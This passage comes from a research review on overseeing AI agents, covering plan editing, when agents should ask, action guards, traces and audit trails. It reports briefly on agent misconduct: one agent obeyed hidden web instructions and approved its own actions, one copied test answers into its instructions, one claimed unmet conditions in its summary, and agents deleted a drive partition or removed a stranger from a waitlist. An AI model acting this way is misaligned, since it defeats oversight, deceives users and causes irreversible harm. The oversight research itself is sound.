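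Each participant corrected eight plans, four with each version, and ran each one to answer a question. The questions included the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books and the distance between two basketball players' birthplaces. Participants got the right answer in 37 of 52 tasks (71.2%) with the basic tools and 33 of 52 (63.5%) with the full set. They took just over eight minutes per task with either version. The study is too small to show that the additional tools made the results worse, but there is no sign that they helped people produce better plans.

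Participants did find editing the graph easier with the full set of tools, rating the mental effort at 3.9 out of 7, compared with 4.4 for the basic set. But He and colleagues conclude that checking that a change fits the rest of the plan is harder than making the edit.

Two members of the team also scored whether each finished plan contained the three steps essential to its task. The average was 2.9 out of 3 with the basic tools and 2.8 with the full set, yet people still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong. The plans may have contained mistakes inside the steps, or the agents may have found the wrong facts. One task was to find the average tuition at the top five universities on the West Coast. A plan can include "Find the top five universities" without specifying whose ranking the agent will use, much as the photo plan doesn't specify what makes two pictures duplicates.

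Participants saw commenting on the whole plan as easy but risky, because the model might change something they wanted to keep. One compared it to "rolling a dice". To test this risk separately, He and colleagues had a model repair 1,150 damaged plans. When it rewrote a whole plan, it left 97% to 100% of the steps outside the damaged part unchanged on average, depending on the type of repair. When it rewrote only the selected part, the rest stayed the same, but the new part often fitted badly. For maths problems, plans repaired this way gave the right answer 54.5% of the time, compared with 84.0% after a complete rewrite.

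Even a few unexpected changes matter to someone approving a plan. Suppose the photo owner has read a 20-step plan and asks for one correction. If the model rewrites the whole plan, he has to compare both versions to see whether the other 19 steps have changed. AMBIPOM reports in the chat which boxes the model added or removed. Highlighting every changed word would save him more work, because rewording a rule can matter as much as adding a box.

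Ten of the 13 participants usually reviewed and corrected the plan before running it, while three ran it early and looked for failures. Both groups checked less as the session went on. They inspected the results of individual steps early on but later accepted results that merely looked plausible, and they came to trust the model's merging and splitting tools more. The sessions lasted 70 to 171 minutes, so tiredness is a likely cause. Anthropic's testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. A plan graph reduces the number of separate prompts, but the person still has to stay attentive through every box in it.

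Both versions in this study displayed the plan as a graph, so the results don't show whether a graph is better than text. The participants were also extremely experienced with AI.

### A graph that the user never sees

*PlanTogether* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) was built for people who know their own field but not AI. It was designed to help clients describe an AI application before they hire an expert to develop it. A used-car dealer, for example, might want a system that stops the business overpaying for cars. The client has to explain the aim, the available data, the budget and much else, and many of these answers depend on one another.

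The program stores the questions in a graph with 58 nodes and 327 edges, but clients see something like an ordinary web form. The team tried several drawings of the graph in pilot studies and found that clients were often unfamiliar with them and overwhelmed. This is the most direct evidence here about how people without technical training react to a graph. However, a drawing with 327 edges would overwhelm most developers too, and a much smaller one, such as three boxes about photographs, might cause no trouble.

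The hidden graph determines which question comes next. If a client can't answer a question, the program asks other questions that would help and then returns to the first. It also uses earlier answers to write tips and suggest up to three replies. An overview at the top of the page shows how the plan is developing.

In the main study, 18 people from fields such as medicine, retail and education each spent three hours planning an application of their own. All had at least a bachelor's degree in a field other than computing. Nine used PlanTogether, nine used a plain form with the same questions, and both groups had a chatbot. AI experts who didn't know which system each participant had used gave the PlanTogether plans a median quality score of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for the plans made with the form. They also thought the PlanTogether plans were closer to something a developer could carry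 out and reflected more of the participants' own expertise.

The statistical tests somewhat overstate the strength of this evidence, because they count each expert rating separately although the ratings cover only 18 plans. The plain form also lacked the tips, the suggestions and the overview, so the contribution of each is unknown.

A smaller preliminary study shows which faults these clients could catch. Twelve people with expertise in other fields received 128 suggested answers, 25 of them faulty. They rejected or revised all 23 suggestions that contradicted the rest of their plan. They accepted the other two, which were consistent with the plan but didn't answer the question. They accepted only 47 of the 103 sound suggestions without changes, but rejecting a sound suggestion did little harm because they could write their own answer.

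These results agree with the earlier prediction that non-technical users judge requests well when the facts come from their own lives or work. The clients knew their own plans and could recognise a contradiction. However, they were planning what somebody else should build, not approving actions an agent was about to take. No study described here showed an agent's plan as a graph to people selected for their lack of technical background.

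PlanTogether suggests another way to use a graph, one that would help the photo owner without requiring him to read it. The agent could record in the graph that the deletion depends on what counts as a duplicate, notice that he has never said what does, and ask him in ordinary words.

### Taking part in a plan and knowing when to trust it

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people who help to write a plan know when to trust it. The study involved 248 people and six everyday tasks, including booking a flight and paying by credit card. The agent first wrote a plan in numbered steps, then carried it out one action at a time in a simulation. The researchers examined what happened when users took part in the planning, the execution or both.

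Involvement helped people repair imperfect plans and correct mistakes during execution, which could improve the results. But it did not calibrate their trust, which would mean trusting the agent when it was right and distrusting it when it was wrong. He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting an agent that was wrong.

Both findings can be true, because correcting a mistake and judging the whole plan are different tasks. A user may notice a wrong departure date, fix it, and then feel more confident about a payment step that still contains an error. Final approval requires judging the whole plan, so careful edits aren't enough to show that the approval was sound.

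Involvement also had drawbacks. People found it mentally demanding and felt less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks their changes made the plan worse. The photo owner could make his plan worse by removing a step called "Compare file contents" because it sounds slow and technical, leaving only the comparison of names. An edit button lets him change the plan without showing him what a step is for. The researchers, He and colleagues, recommend adapting the user's involvement to the task and the person instead of requiring the same amount everywhere.

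The plans in this experiment were lists, so it doesn't show whether a graph would have done better. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) studied both trust and an editable graph, but the graph described a video rather than a plan. Participants watched a short clip of someone doing household tasks and answered a question about the order of events. They then saw an answer presented as the AI's. Half of them could also see and correct a graph of the people, objects and actions in the clip.

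The sample consisted of 56 people at the Politecnico di Milano, 45 of them from computer science and engineering. Another 31 people opened the study but didn't complete a full session. After each of seven videos, participants said whether they would reject the AI's help with a similar task, use it and check the result, or delegate the task fully. They chose to check in 58.7% of cases and to delegate fully in 12.2%.

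All 28 people who had the graph interacted with it, and 16 of them changed or deleted something. They were also more willing to delegate, with odds about 81 times as high as for people without the graph, after adjustment for trust and other factors. The 95% confidence interval runs from 21 to 313, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The groups were also uneven. For instance, 13 participants saw deliberately wrong answers, and ten of them had the graph.

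The graph didn't reliably improve the match between people's trust and their willingness to delegate, but this measure has little to do with whether they were right. Someone who trusted a wrong answer and would have delegated fully counted as a match, while someone who trusted the AI but still wanted to check its work counted as a mismatch, even though checking may be more sensible.

A graph may make people more willing to hand over a task without making them better at deciding when to do so. Researchers should test this properly with agents' plans. If a product's makers measured only how many plans people approved, an attractive graph could easily make the product appear successful.

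### Planning while the work is under way

AIPOM and AMBIPOM let users run a single step, inspect the result and then change the rest of the plan. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built *Cocoa* around this way of working. They designed it for scientists, who often don't know what they'll need next until they have seen the results of the last search.

In Cocoa, the plan appears as an editable list inside the scientist's document. Its method comes from computational notebooks, in which a data analyst runs a program one piece at a time and looks at each result before continuing. A user might let the agent search for papers, add two that it missed, rewrite the next step based on the results, and then run that step. If a result is poor, the user can correct it or rerun the step before later steps use it.

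Feng and colleagues interviewed nine doctoral students and ran design exercises with them, then tested Cocoa in a laboratory study with 16 researchers. Compared with a strong chat-based assistant, Cocoa gave the researchers more control over the agent and was just as easy to use. Seven researchers then used it in their own work for a week and valued being able to divide the steps explicitly between themselves and the agent. The studies concerned research tasks, where the user is an expert in the subject and a poor literature search does little damage. They weren't designed to measure how often people approve a harmful step.

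This way of working could let the photo owner check the duplicates before the agent deletes them. When he first sees the plan, the list of duplicates doesn't exist yet, so he can judge only the word "duplicates", however well the plan is drawn. If the agent runs "Find duplicates" and then stops, he can look through the pictures it found, as he could with YoloFS or a trial run. He could then take any wrong ones off the list, change the next step from deleting files to moving them into a separate folder, or keep the final choice for himself.

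This depends on the early steps being harmless. Listing files on his own computer changes nothing, but an agent that uploaded the family's pictures to an online comparison service would already have done something he might have refused. The list could also contain 2,000 pairs, and he would be as unlikely to check them all as a developer is to read the hundredth prompt of the day.

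## Studies of when and what to ask during a task

If the agent pauses before deleting the duplicate photos it has found, their owner can look at them first, but every pause takes some of his time. Designers have to decide when the agent should ask, and whether it should ask for permission or offer a choice.

### Four times to ask

| When the agent asks | What the user gains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
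| Before it starts | No work is wasted | The user has only a plan to judge, because there are no results yet |
| At intervals | A mistake surfaces before much work depends on it | The agent interrupts even when all is well |
| Before irreversible steps | The user can still prevent permanent damage | The software has to recognise those steps |
| At the end | One interruption, with the result in view | Later work may need redoing, and a deletion or a sent email can't be undone |

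Standing rules settle some questions even earlier, although most of the rules Yan's participants set told the assistant to ask anyway.

Asking late can waste a lot of work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 actions on a quarterly report before it discovers that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. One question at the second step could have prevented this.

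Asking also has drawbacks. *LHAW* (2026) lists three: the interruption itself, the delay while the agent waits, and the loss of confidence when an agent asks too much. An ideal agent would ask only when the benefit of the answer outweighs them. The delay is partly avoidable. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer, and withdraws its question if it finds the answer first.

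### Confirmation as a scheduling problem

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, began by watching eight people use real agents for five tasks each. The participants usually looked at the final result, went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself".

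The researchers turned this pattern into a model that chooses when to ask. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P*(no mistake) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first mistake at *m*) × [*D* + *F* + *R* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

*C* is the time the check takes. The sum covers every step *m* between the two checks. For each one, *D* is the time to inspect the steps up to the mistake, *F* the time to explain the correction, and *R* the time the agent needs to redo steps *m* to *j*. *V* is the shortest expected time from a given step to the end. A program works backwards from the last step to find the checks that minimize the total.

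The next table compares a single check at the end of a task with a check after every fourth step. It uses timings from one of the paper's simulations, a 16-step image-editing task in which a check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 and redoing a step takes 10. The table assumes that the agent gets the step right the second time. It leaves out the first run and the time to explain the correction, which are the same in both cases.

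| What happens | One check at the end | A check every four steps |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake | 10 s | 40 s |
| Mistake in step 2 | 176 s | 86 s |
| Mistake in step 16 | 78 s | 72 s |

If the mistake is in step 2, the late check takes 10 seconds, followed by 6 seconds to inspect two steps, 150 to redo fifteen steps and 10 to check again. The early check leaves only three steps to redo.

The model can space checks unevenly. In the paper's example, five steps have success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and every check, inspection and repeated step takes one unit of time. Once the user has verified step 1, the printed schedule puts further checks after steps 2, 3 and 5. Applying the published formula to these numbers gives checks only after steps 3 and 5, so the example is more useful for understanding the method than for the exact spacing.

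### What intermediate checks saved

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule with 48 people from a university, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked. Everyone did each kind of task twice, once with the scheduled checks and once with a single check at the end. The agent's mistakes were copies of failures the researchers had seen in real agents.

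Tasks took an average of 228.9 seconds with intermediate checks and 264.7 seconds without them, a reduction of 13.5%. The checks shortened tasks by about 29% when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their work.

The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Every pair of runs in the comparison contained a mistake. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would contain none, and extra checks only add time to those. The agent's work also took up 78% of the total time, so someone who does something else while it works would gain less from a shorter wait and might mind the interruptions more.

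The position of the checks may not matter much when all the steps are alike. In simulations, the schedule was only slightly faster than placing the best number of checks at random. Position matters more when some steps are riskier, and the model then puts more checks among those steps.

The model also schedules fewer checks as agents improve. In a 16-step task, it schedules one after nearly every step if each step has a 70% chance of success, but only one at the end if each has a 99% chance. Even at 99%, there is about a 15% chance of a mistake somewhere in the task. If that mistake is deleting a photograph, the photo owner finds out too late to prevent it. The model accounts only for time, so a lost photograph counts only as the seconds it takes to repeat the step. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

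The model also assumes that a user who checks will recognise a mistake. In the first study, participants missed an error in five of 40 runs. Two of these errors involved hotels. One hotel, for example, cost slightly more than the alternatives but had better transport links, so whether it was a mistake depended on what the traveller wanted.

### A guard on irreversible actions

Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, combines planning at the start with approvals before risky steps (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025). The agent first asks about anything unclear in the request, then proposes a list of steps in plain language. The user can edit the list or ask for changes, and must accept it before work begins. During the task, the user can take over the browser at any time, and the agent can ask for help when it is stuck.

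Before each action, an "action guard" decides whether to ask the user. Developers label every type of action in advance:

- "Always irreversible" actions, such as uploading a file, need the user's approval.
- "Never irreversible" actions, such as scrolling, run at once.
- "Maybe irreversible" actions, such as clicking a button, go to a second model, which decides whether to ask. A click might open a menu or pay for a flight.

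*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes a simpler trigger in Codex, which asks only when an operation would leave its sandbox. Software can detect this more easily, but a step can be irreversible inside the sandbox or harmless outside it.

Mozannar and colleagues used a simulated user to test how much human help improves an agent's answers to 162 questions that require web searches and work with files. The simulated user was a language model that had a human-written plan for each question. The agent answered 30.3% of the questions correctly alone and 51.9% with the simulated user's help, although it asked for help in only 10% of tasks. Some of the gain may not have come from collaboration, because the simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. The test also provides little evidence about approvals, because the simulated user was there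 to help solve problems, not to catch harmful actions.

In a separate study, 12 people with some experience of agents supervised three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing aquarium tickets. Six thought approving an item for the shopping cart was unnecessary, while several wanted to approve payments. Five wanted the agent to ask more questions when a task was underspecified. One wanted to be asked about budget and diet before a restaurant search. Participants often edited plans, usually to add their own preferences. Four wanted a third option besides approving or refusing an action.

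The 12 participants wanted fewer requests for permission and more questions about what they wanted. This finding is only suggestive because the sample was so small, and nobody tested whether the guard made participants better at refusing bad actions.

The researchers also tried 24 attacks, including web pages with hidden instructions, and none succeeded with the normal protections on. The guard was only one of those protections, so the result doesn't show how much it contributed. With the protections off, hidden instructions led the agent to log into its own interface and approve its own actions. An approval system therefore needs to prevent the agent from using the approval controls.

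### Pausing when the choice belongs to the user

*Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser agent for blind and low-vision people that pauses when it finds a choice the user hasn't made. The researchers first had four people use an ordinary agent for a week. It reported 484 tasks as complete but had done only 189 correctly. In another 182, the request left something open. For example, one person asked for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water, and the agent picked one of several at the same price without mentioning that they differed in flavour and rating.

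In interviews, participants said that in 95% of such cases they hadn't realised there was a choice. The sample was tiny, but the result shows a weakness of relying on users to interrupt, because they can't object to a decision they don't know about. For the same reason, the photo owner can't object to the comparison of file names.

At each step, Morae's model generates questions about possible ambiguities and answers them. If it finds an ambiguity, it gathers any missing details the user needs to choose, then pauses. In the sparkling water example, it lists the products with their differences and lets the user select one. When a request leaves several things open, such as a flight's date and class, it builds a small form and states any default values.

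In a test of 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause, about 60% of Morae's pauses came at the right step. It paused at about 70% of the places where it should have, compared with 59% for OpenAI's Operator, an agent available at the time. But Operator did better on tasks that needed no pause, completing 55.5% of them to Morae's 44.8%.

Ten blind and low-vision people then tried Morae, Operator and the ordinary agent. With Morae, they made an average of 4.0 choices that matched their preferences and completed 5.5 tasks, compared with 3.0 and 3.9 with Operator. They also took longer with Morae, at 129 seconds a task compared with 87. In Zhou and colleagues' model, that extra time would count against Morae, but all ten people preferred it.

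Some of that preference may come from differences other than the pauses. Morae gave sound cues and worked in the user's own browser, while Operator streamed images of a remote browser, which a screen reader can't easily read. The study also concerns people who can't see the options rather than people without technical skills, since its participants included software engineers.

### "May I?" and "Which do you want?"

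In a permission question, the agent asks whether it may do something. To answer well, the user has to predict what the action will do and judge whether that is acceptable. In a preference question, the agent asks which of several outcomes the user wants, and if it describes them correctly, the user only has to know which one they prefer.

The evidence suggests that non-technical users can answer questions about their preferences better than requests for permission. Many Android users misunderstood the permissions they granted, and participants in Hossain and colleagues' study approved more than half of the harmful requests in a conventional prompt. By contrast, PlanTogether's clients caught the suggestions that contradicted their own plans, and Morae's users chose better when they could see the alternatives. However, no study seems to have tested both kinds of question with the same people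 and the same action, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

Developers gain less from the change when they can read the command, but they also have preferences that aren't visible in the command, such as what "clean up the PR" should include.

A preference question works only if its options lead to different results. In this invented example, the photo owner's agent has found 214 files with "(1)" in their names. "Delete now" and "Delete after this step" would both approve the deletion. He needs options with different outcomes, and he needs the consequences stated in terms of his pictures and his relatives.

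| Option | What happens | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the pictures first | The agent deletes nothing and lists the files whose pictures match | None needed |
| Move the 214 files to a folder on this computer | They disappear from relatives' devices, but no space is freed here | Move them back at any time |
| Delete the 214 files | They disappear from everyone's devices, including any that are not duplicates | None |
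| Leave everything alone | No space is freed | None needed |

Without the last option, he could refuse only by abandoning the conversation. *Designing For Agentic AI*, by the user-experience researcher Yocco, includes a similar option in a plan for a cancelled flight, with buttons that read "Proceed with this Plan", "Edit Plan" and "Handle it Myself". Yocco also advises telling people how long they can undo an action, for instance 15 minutes, and suggests a target of users accepting more than 85% of plans without editing them. That target needs care, because a high approval rate is as ambiguous here as it was for Claude Code's prompts.

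The agent that writes the options can still mislead the user by omitting the safest one or misdescribing a consequence. An agent following an attacker's instructions could make every option harmful. A preference question can therefore replace the wording of a permission prompt, but not the mechanism that blocks unapproved actions.

### Finding the points where an agent guesses

Yocco's *Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)* describes the decision node audit, which helps designers find where these questions belong. Designers, engineers and someone who knows the subject draw every step the agent takes. They mark each point where the agent makes a best guess because nothing matches exactly, and work out what it compares there. Then they write a plain message for that point and test it with users.

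One team did such an audit for an agent that reviewed supplier contracts. At one point, the agent had to decide whether a 90% match between a liability clause and company rules was good enough. Before the audit, the screen showed only "Reviewing contracts". Afterward, it showed that the clause differed from the standard template and that the agent was analysing the risk.

Yocco reports that such messages gave users more confidence. This is a practitioner's experience, with no comparison group or published figures, and users can become more confident without making better decisions. The new contract message tells the user about the guess but doesn't ask what to do about it. An audit of the photo agent would identify the point where it treats a matching name as a matching picture, which is when the agent needs to ask the owner.

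Yocco uses a chart to decide how much to interrupt, sorting the marked points by impact and by whether the user can undo the action. Deleting a server requires explicit permission, while renaming a file needs only a log entry. Some of the chart's other examples are doubtful. It treats archiving an email as irreversible and sending a draft to a client as reversible, although most email programs let users restore an archived message and few can recall one that the client has read. A team that uses the chart should try to undo each action in the real product before deciding that the agent needn't ask.

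## Studies of traces and audit trails

If a designer decides that an action needs only a log entry, the user can check it only afterwards, using the record the agent leaves. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) use "trace" to mean everything an agent shows about its progress: the planned steps, a description of each action and the reason for it, summaries, links to sources, and screenshots.

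A trace may not show what the agent executed. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) could record every action of an open-source agent, but only the stated thoughts and screenshots of the ChatGPT and Manus agents. The researchers had to guess those two agents' actions from the thoughts, as would an ordinary user of those products.

Unlike a trace, an audit trail must still exist after the session ends, be searchable, and record who decided what. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public documents about agents and found that 37 clearly described monitoring or traces. But according to the paper, a record that an agent called a service doesn't show who authorised the call or whether anyone checked the result.

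### Ten wrong answers about an aquarium

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how well people use a trace to find mistakes. All three used Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype described in the previous section, and each had 12 participants who worked for a large technology firm and already knew something about agents. The first study has the same three tasks and number of participants as the earlier Magentic-UI study. These two studies are probably based on the same sessions, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

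In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer.

The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants realised this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching.

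The other tasks went better. Five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes were wrong, usually because the agent hadn't scrolled down the page. One of nine pizza orders was also wrong. The log showed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two, so reading the log more carefully wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Several looked mainly at the final answer and opened the details only if something seemed odd. An estimated ticket price might not seem odd. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

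### Why a sensible process misled people

For the second study, the researchers replaced the long trace with three kinds of summary, which they wrote by hand:

- A flowchart showed the main actions as boxes and their order as arrows.
- A text with citations explained the answer and linked its claims to screenshots.
- A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had apparently met, and the assumptions the agent had made.

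Participants imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether its answer was right. Eight of them had taken part in the first study. They still had access to the full trace. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 s |
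| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 s |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. But a reasonable process can lead to a wrong answer. A flowchart of the aquarium task might read "Find pass price", "Find ticket prices", "Multiply by four" and "Subtract", which are the steps a careful person would take. It would not show that the youth price in the second step was an estimate.

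A flowchart encourages readers to compare the agent's steps with their own approach. A list of requirements leads them to ask whether each ticket price came from the aquarium, and in a list of assumptions they can read directly that one did not. One participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent had failed to find, while the other two summaries conveyed unjustified confidence.

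The tasks could also explain part of the difference. Each summary had its own three tasks, so the flowchart's may have been harder, and its results differed from the specification's by only six answers. People also spent over two minutes longer on each answer with the specification, and they opened the full trace eight times with it, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. Some of them may have found the errors through that extra work.

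Information about the process helped some people. One participant caught an error by noticing that the flowchart had no step for reading a particular kind of review. Others found the specification hard to follow because it separated the facts from the order in which the agent had found them.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

The third study therefore combined the specification with the full trace and linked each requirement and assumption to the steps and screenshots behind it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the ordinary trace and four with the combined design. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the first two rows are calculated from the published averages.

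| | Ordinary trace | Combined design |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The researchers report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations; 0.2 is considered small and 0.8 large. When people found an error, they found it faster with the combined design (−0.65), though the confidence interval includes zero. Across all answers, people were only about 12 seconds faster with that design (−0.29).

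Overall accuracy barely changed, rising from 72.9% to 77.1% (0.18), or two more correct judgements out of 48. People rejected two fewer right answers but accepted just as many wrong ones as before.

The change in confidence is more worrying. When people missed an error, they were more confident with the combined design than with the ordinary trace (0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88). With the ordinary trace, they were less confident about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones. That difference disappeared with the combined design, so someone who rechecks answers only when unsure would lose a useful cue.

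Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers based the ticks on the trace, so a requirement got a green tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. This could easily happen in a real product. *HANSEL* (2026) describes a shopping agent that claims in its summary that the chosen product meets every condition, although it never applied the right filters.

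Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit of the new design. People would seldom do the task themselves in everyday use. In a product, a model would have to write the requirements and assumptions, and it might miss the assumption that matters.

Studies of models' written reasoning have similar findings, though they concern answers instead of actions. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people earned money for each correct judgement. Of the answers they judged correct, 41.9% were wrong when they saw a reasoning trace and 43.6% were wrong when they saw a summary of the reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who agreed with a model's answer were less likely to notice flaws in its reasoning.

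Visualizing a model's reasoning hasn't yet made people better at judging its answers. In *ReTrace* (2025), people judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with the raw text, and 16 and 17 of 18 with two kinds of visualization. The questions were too easy to show much improvement, but some participants said the visualizations had made them more confident.

### Finding a fact and judging a result

A better display does help people look things up. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that separates an agent's reasoning, tool calls, files and timings into different views. Eight people answered questions about recorded runs of 19 to 40 minutes, such as which files the agent had produced or how long a step had taken. They averaged 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with an existing dashboard with the same kinds of information. Accuracy was also higher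 with AgentGUI, at 93% compared with 80%.

One participant scored only 50% with the dashboard. The other seven averaged about 84% with it, so the typical gain in accuracy was probably smaller than the reported figures suggest. The quiz also included instructions on where to look in each interface.

The researchers chose these questions, and the trace contained the answers. A user checking whether a result is right has to think of the questions and may need facts that aren't in the trace. In one of the recorded runs, the agent was improving a set of instructions for answering medical questions. It wrote the answers to the practice questions into the instructions, which then scored 100% in practice and 42% on the real test. A reader could list every file and timing correctly without noticing that the agent had copied in the answers.

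Another approach is to let people ask questions about the record. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built an "audit agent", a model that answers questions about a research agent's stored work and can repeat its analyses. They planted errors in a research paper and gave eight reviewers an hour to find them. The four reviewers with the audit agent found an average of 3.50 planted errors, while the four with only the paper and the code found an average of 0.25.

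The difference is large, but the groups were tiny, and the second group didn't have the agent's logs. Some planted errors may have contradicted only those logs, so the study can't separate the benefit of the audit agent from that of the record itself. Of the 33 problems reported with the audit agent, 19 matched no planted error. Some of these may have been real errors by the audited agent, and others false alarms.

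Checkers can miss a problem even in a complete record if the evidence is scattered. In a test without people, models checked reports against the traces of several research agents. One report had dropped a warning that the agent had used the same data both to choose a model and to test it. All three checks missed the omission because the evidence in the trace was spread over several experiments.

### Who decided what

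GitHub Next says today's planning tools don't show whether a person or the agent made a decision, or whether anyone discussed it. Its prototype, Chopin, therefore keeps a lasting log of decisions, with the outcomes of comment threads and people's answers to the agent's questions each linked to the part of the plan they affected. A developer who finds an odd step could see that a colleague chose it for a reason, or that nobody discussed it. The log is meant to help the team know when to question a decision, not to assign blame.

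Chopin updates these links as the plan changes. That suits people who are still writing the plan, but an audit trail also has to keep the old versions to show which wording a person approved.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five questions that a record should answer: what happened, in what context, whether it followed the rules, who was responsible, and whether the record is trustworthy. In the paper's example, an agent reads customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions, but not that a rule blocked the first version of the email or that a person approved the second. Without those entries, an auditor can't tell whether the agent fixed the problem or worked around the rule.

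A log that doesn't record approvals can't show whether an agent asked before taking an action such as deleting files, even if it records many other events. *Right to History* (2026) similarly criticizes LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, because it can pause for approval but doesn't keep verifiable proof that it did.

A record is also weak evidence if the agent or somebody else can change it unnoticed. Giving each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry helps protect the record, because changing an old entry invalidates every later code. In Nian and colleagues' tests, checking actions before they ran and keeping this kind of record added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is a poor reason to leave out the protection.

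For the deletion of the family photographs, a useful record would separate the owner's decisions from the agent's.

| Decision | Who made it | What the owner saw |
|---|---|---|
| Free some space | Owner | His own request |
| Treat "(1)" in a file name as the sign of a duplicate | Agent | Nothing |
| Delete the files without using the trash | Agent | Nothing |
| Go ahead with the plan | Owner | "Remove duplicate photos" |

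A log containing only the last row would correctly show that the owner approved the deletion, but it would make him look responsible for a rule he never saw. The record has to include the words on the screen as well as the click to show what an approval covered.

### What a later review can and cannot do

If the owner reads this record the next day and decides that he doesn't mind, he has accepted the result. But he didn't authorise the action, because authorisation in Faden and Beauchamp's sense has to come first. He can still use the record to correct a mistake, undo an action or improve the next approval.

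Mistakes are easiest to correct when the agent has only produced information. If the family notices before buying anything that the youth price was an estimate, the agent can redo the calculation.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for undoing an action exactly. There must be a complete record of the earlier state, the user must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. An audit log may meet only the first condition. A list of the deleted photographs' file names wouldn't meet even that one, because it doesn't contain the pictures. A sent email no longer meets the third condition once somebody has read it.

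Restoring an old version can also erase changes that another person made after the agent's edit, as happened in Waghmare and Sufi's tests with text files. Merging the two versions saved both people's work when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but not when they overlapped. If the photo owner restored last week's copy of the whole folder, he could lose the pictures his relatives had added since.

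Some agent actions can't be fully undone. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a user who wanted to clear one project's temporary files. Google's Antigravity agent deleted the entire drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Another agent, while exploring a booking system, removed a stranger from a waiting list and couldn't put them back. That agent's user could read its trace to learn what had happened, but the person who lost their place might never see it.

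The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some way to undo changes in only 27 of 435 works. That count includes systems that only restore the agent's own memory. Even fewer can reverse effects outside the agent, such as a payment.

Reviewing a trail afterward can also help people make their next approval better informed, because they may find damage they hadn't noticed. The photo owner might then tell the agent never to delete files based only on their names. But in most reviews, people would find that nothing went wrong, and in the visual-search experiments, feedback after every answer made people even more reluctant to report rare targets. Showing users mainly the approvals that turned out badly might avoid this effect, though it could also make them refuse too much.

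### Checking during the work instead

In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) argue that people should take part in an agent's work instead of reviewing it at the end. Their spreadsheet agent, Pista, pauses at each important change, explains it and shows the formula. The user can correct just that step or try an alternative while keeping the original. Sixteen people, mostly graduate students with some financial analysts, used both Pista and an ordinary agent that made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

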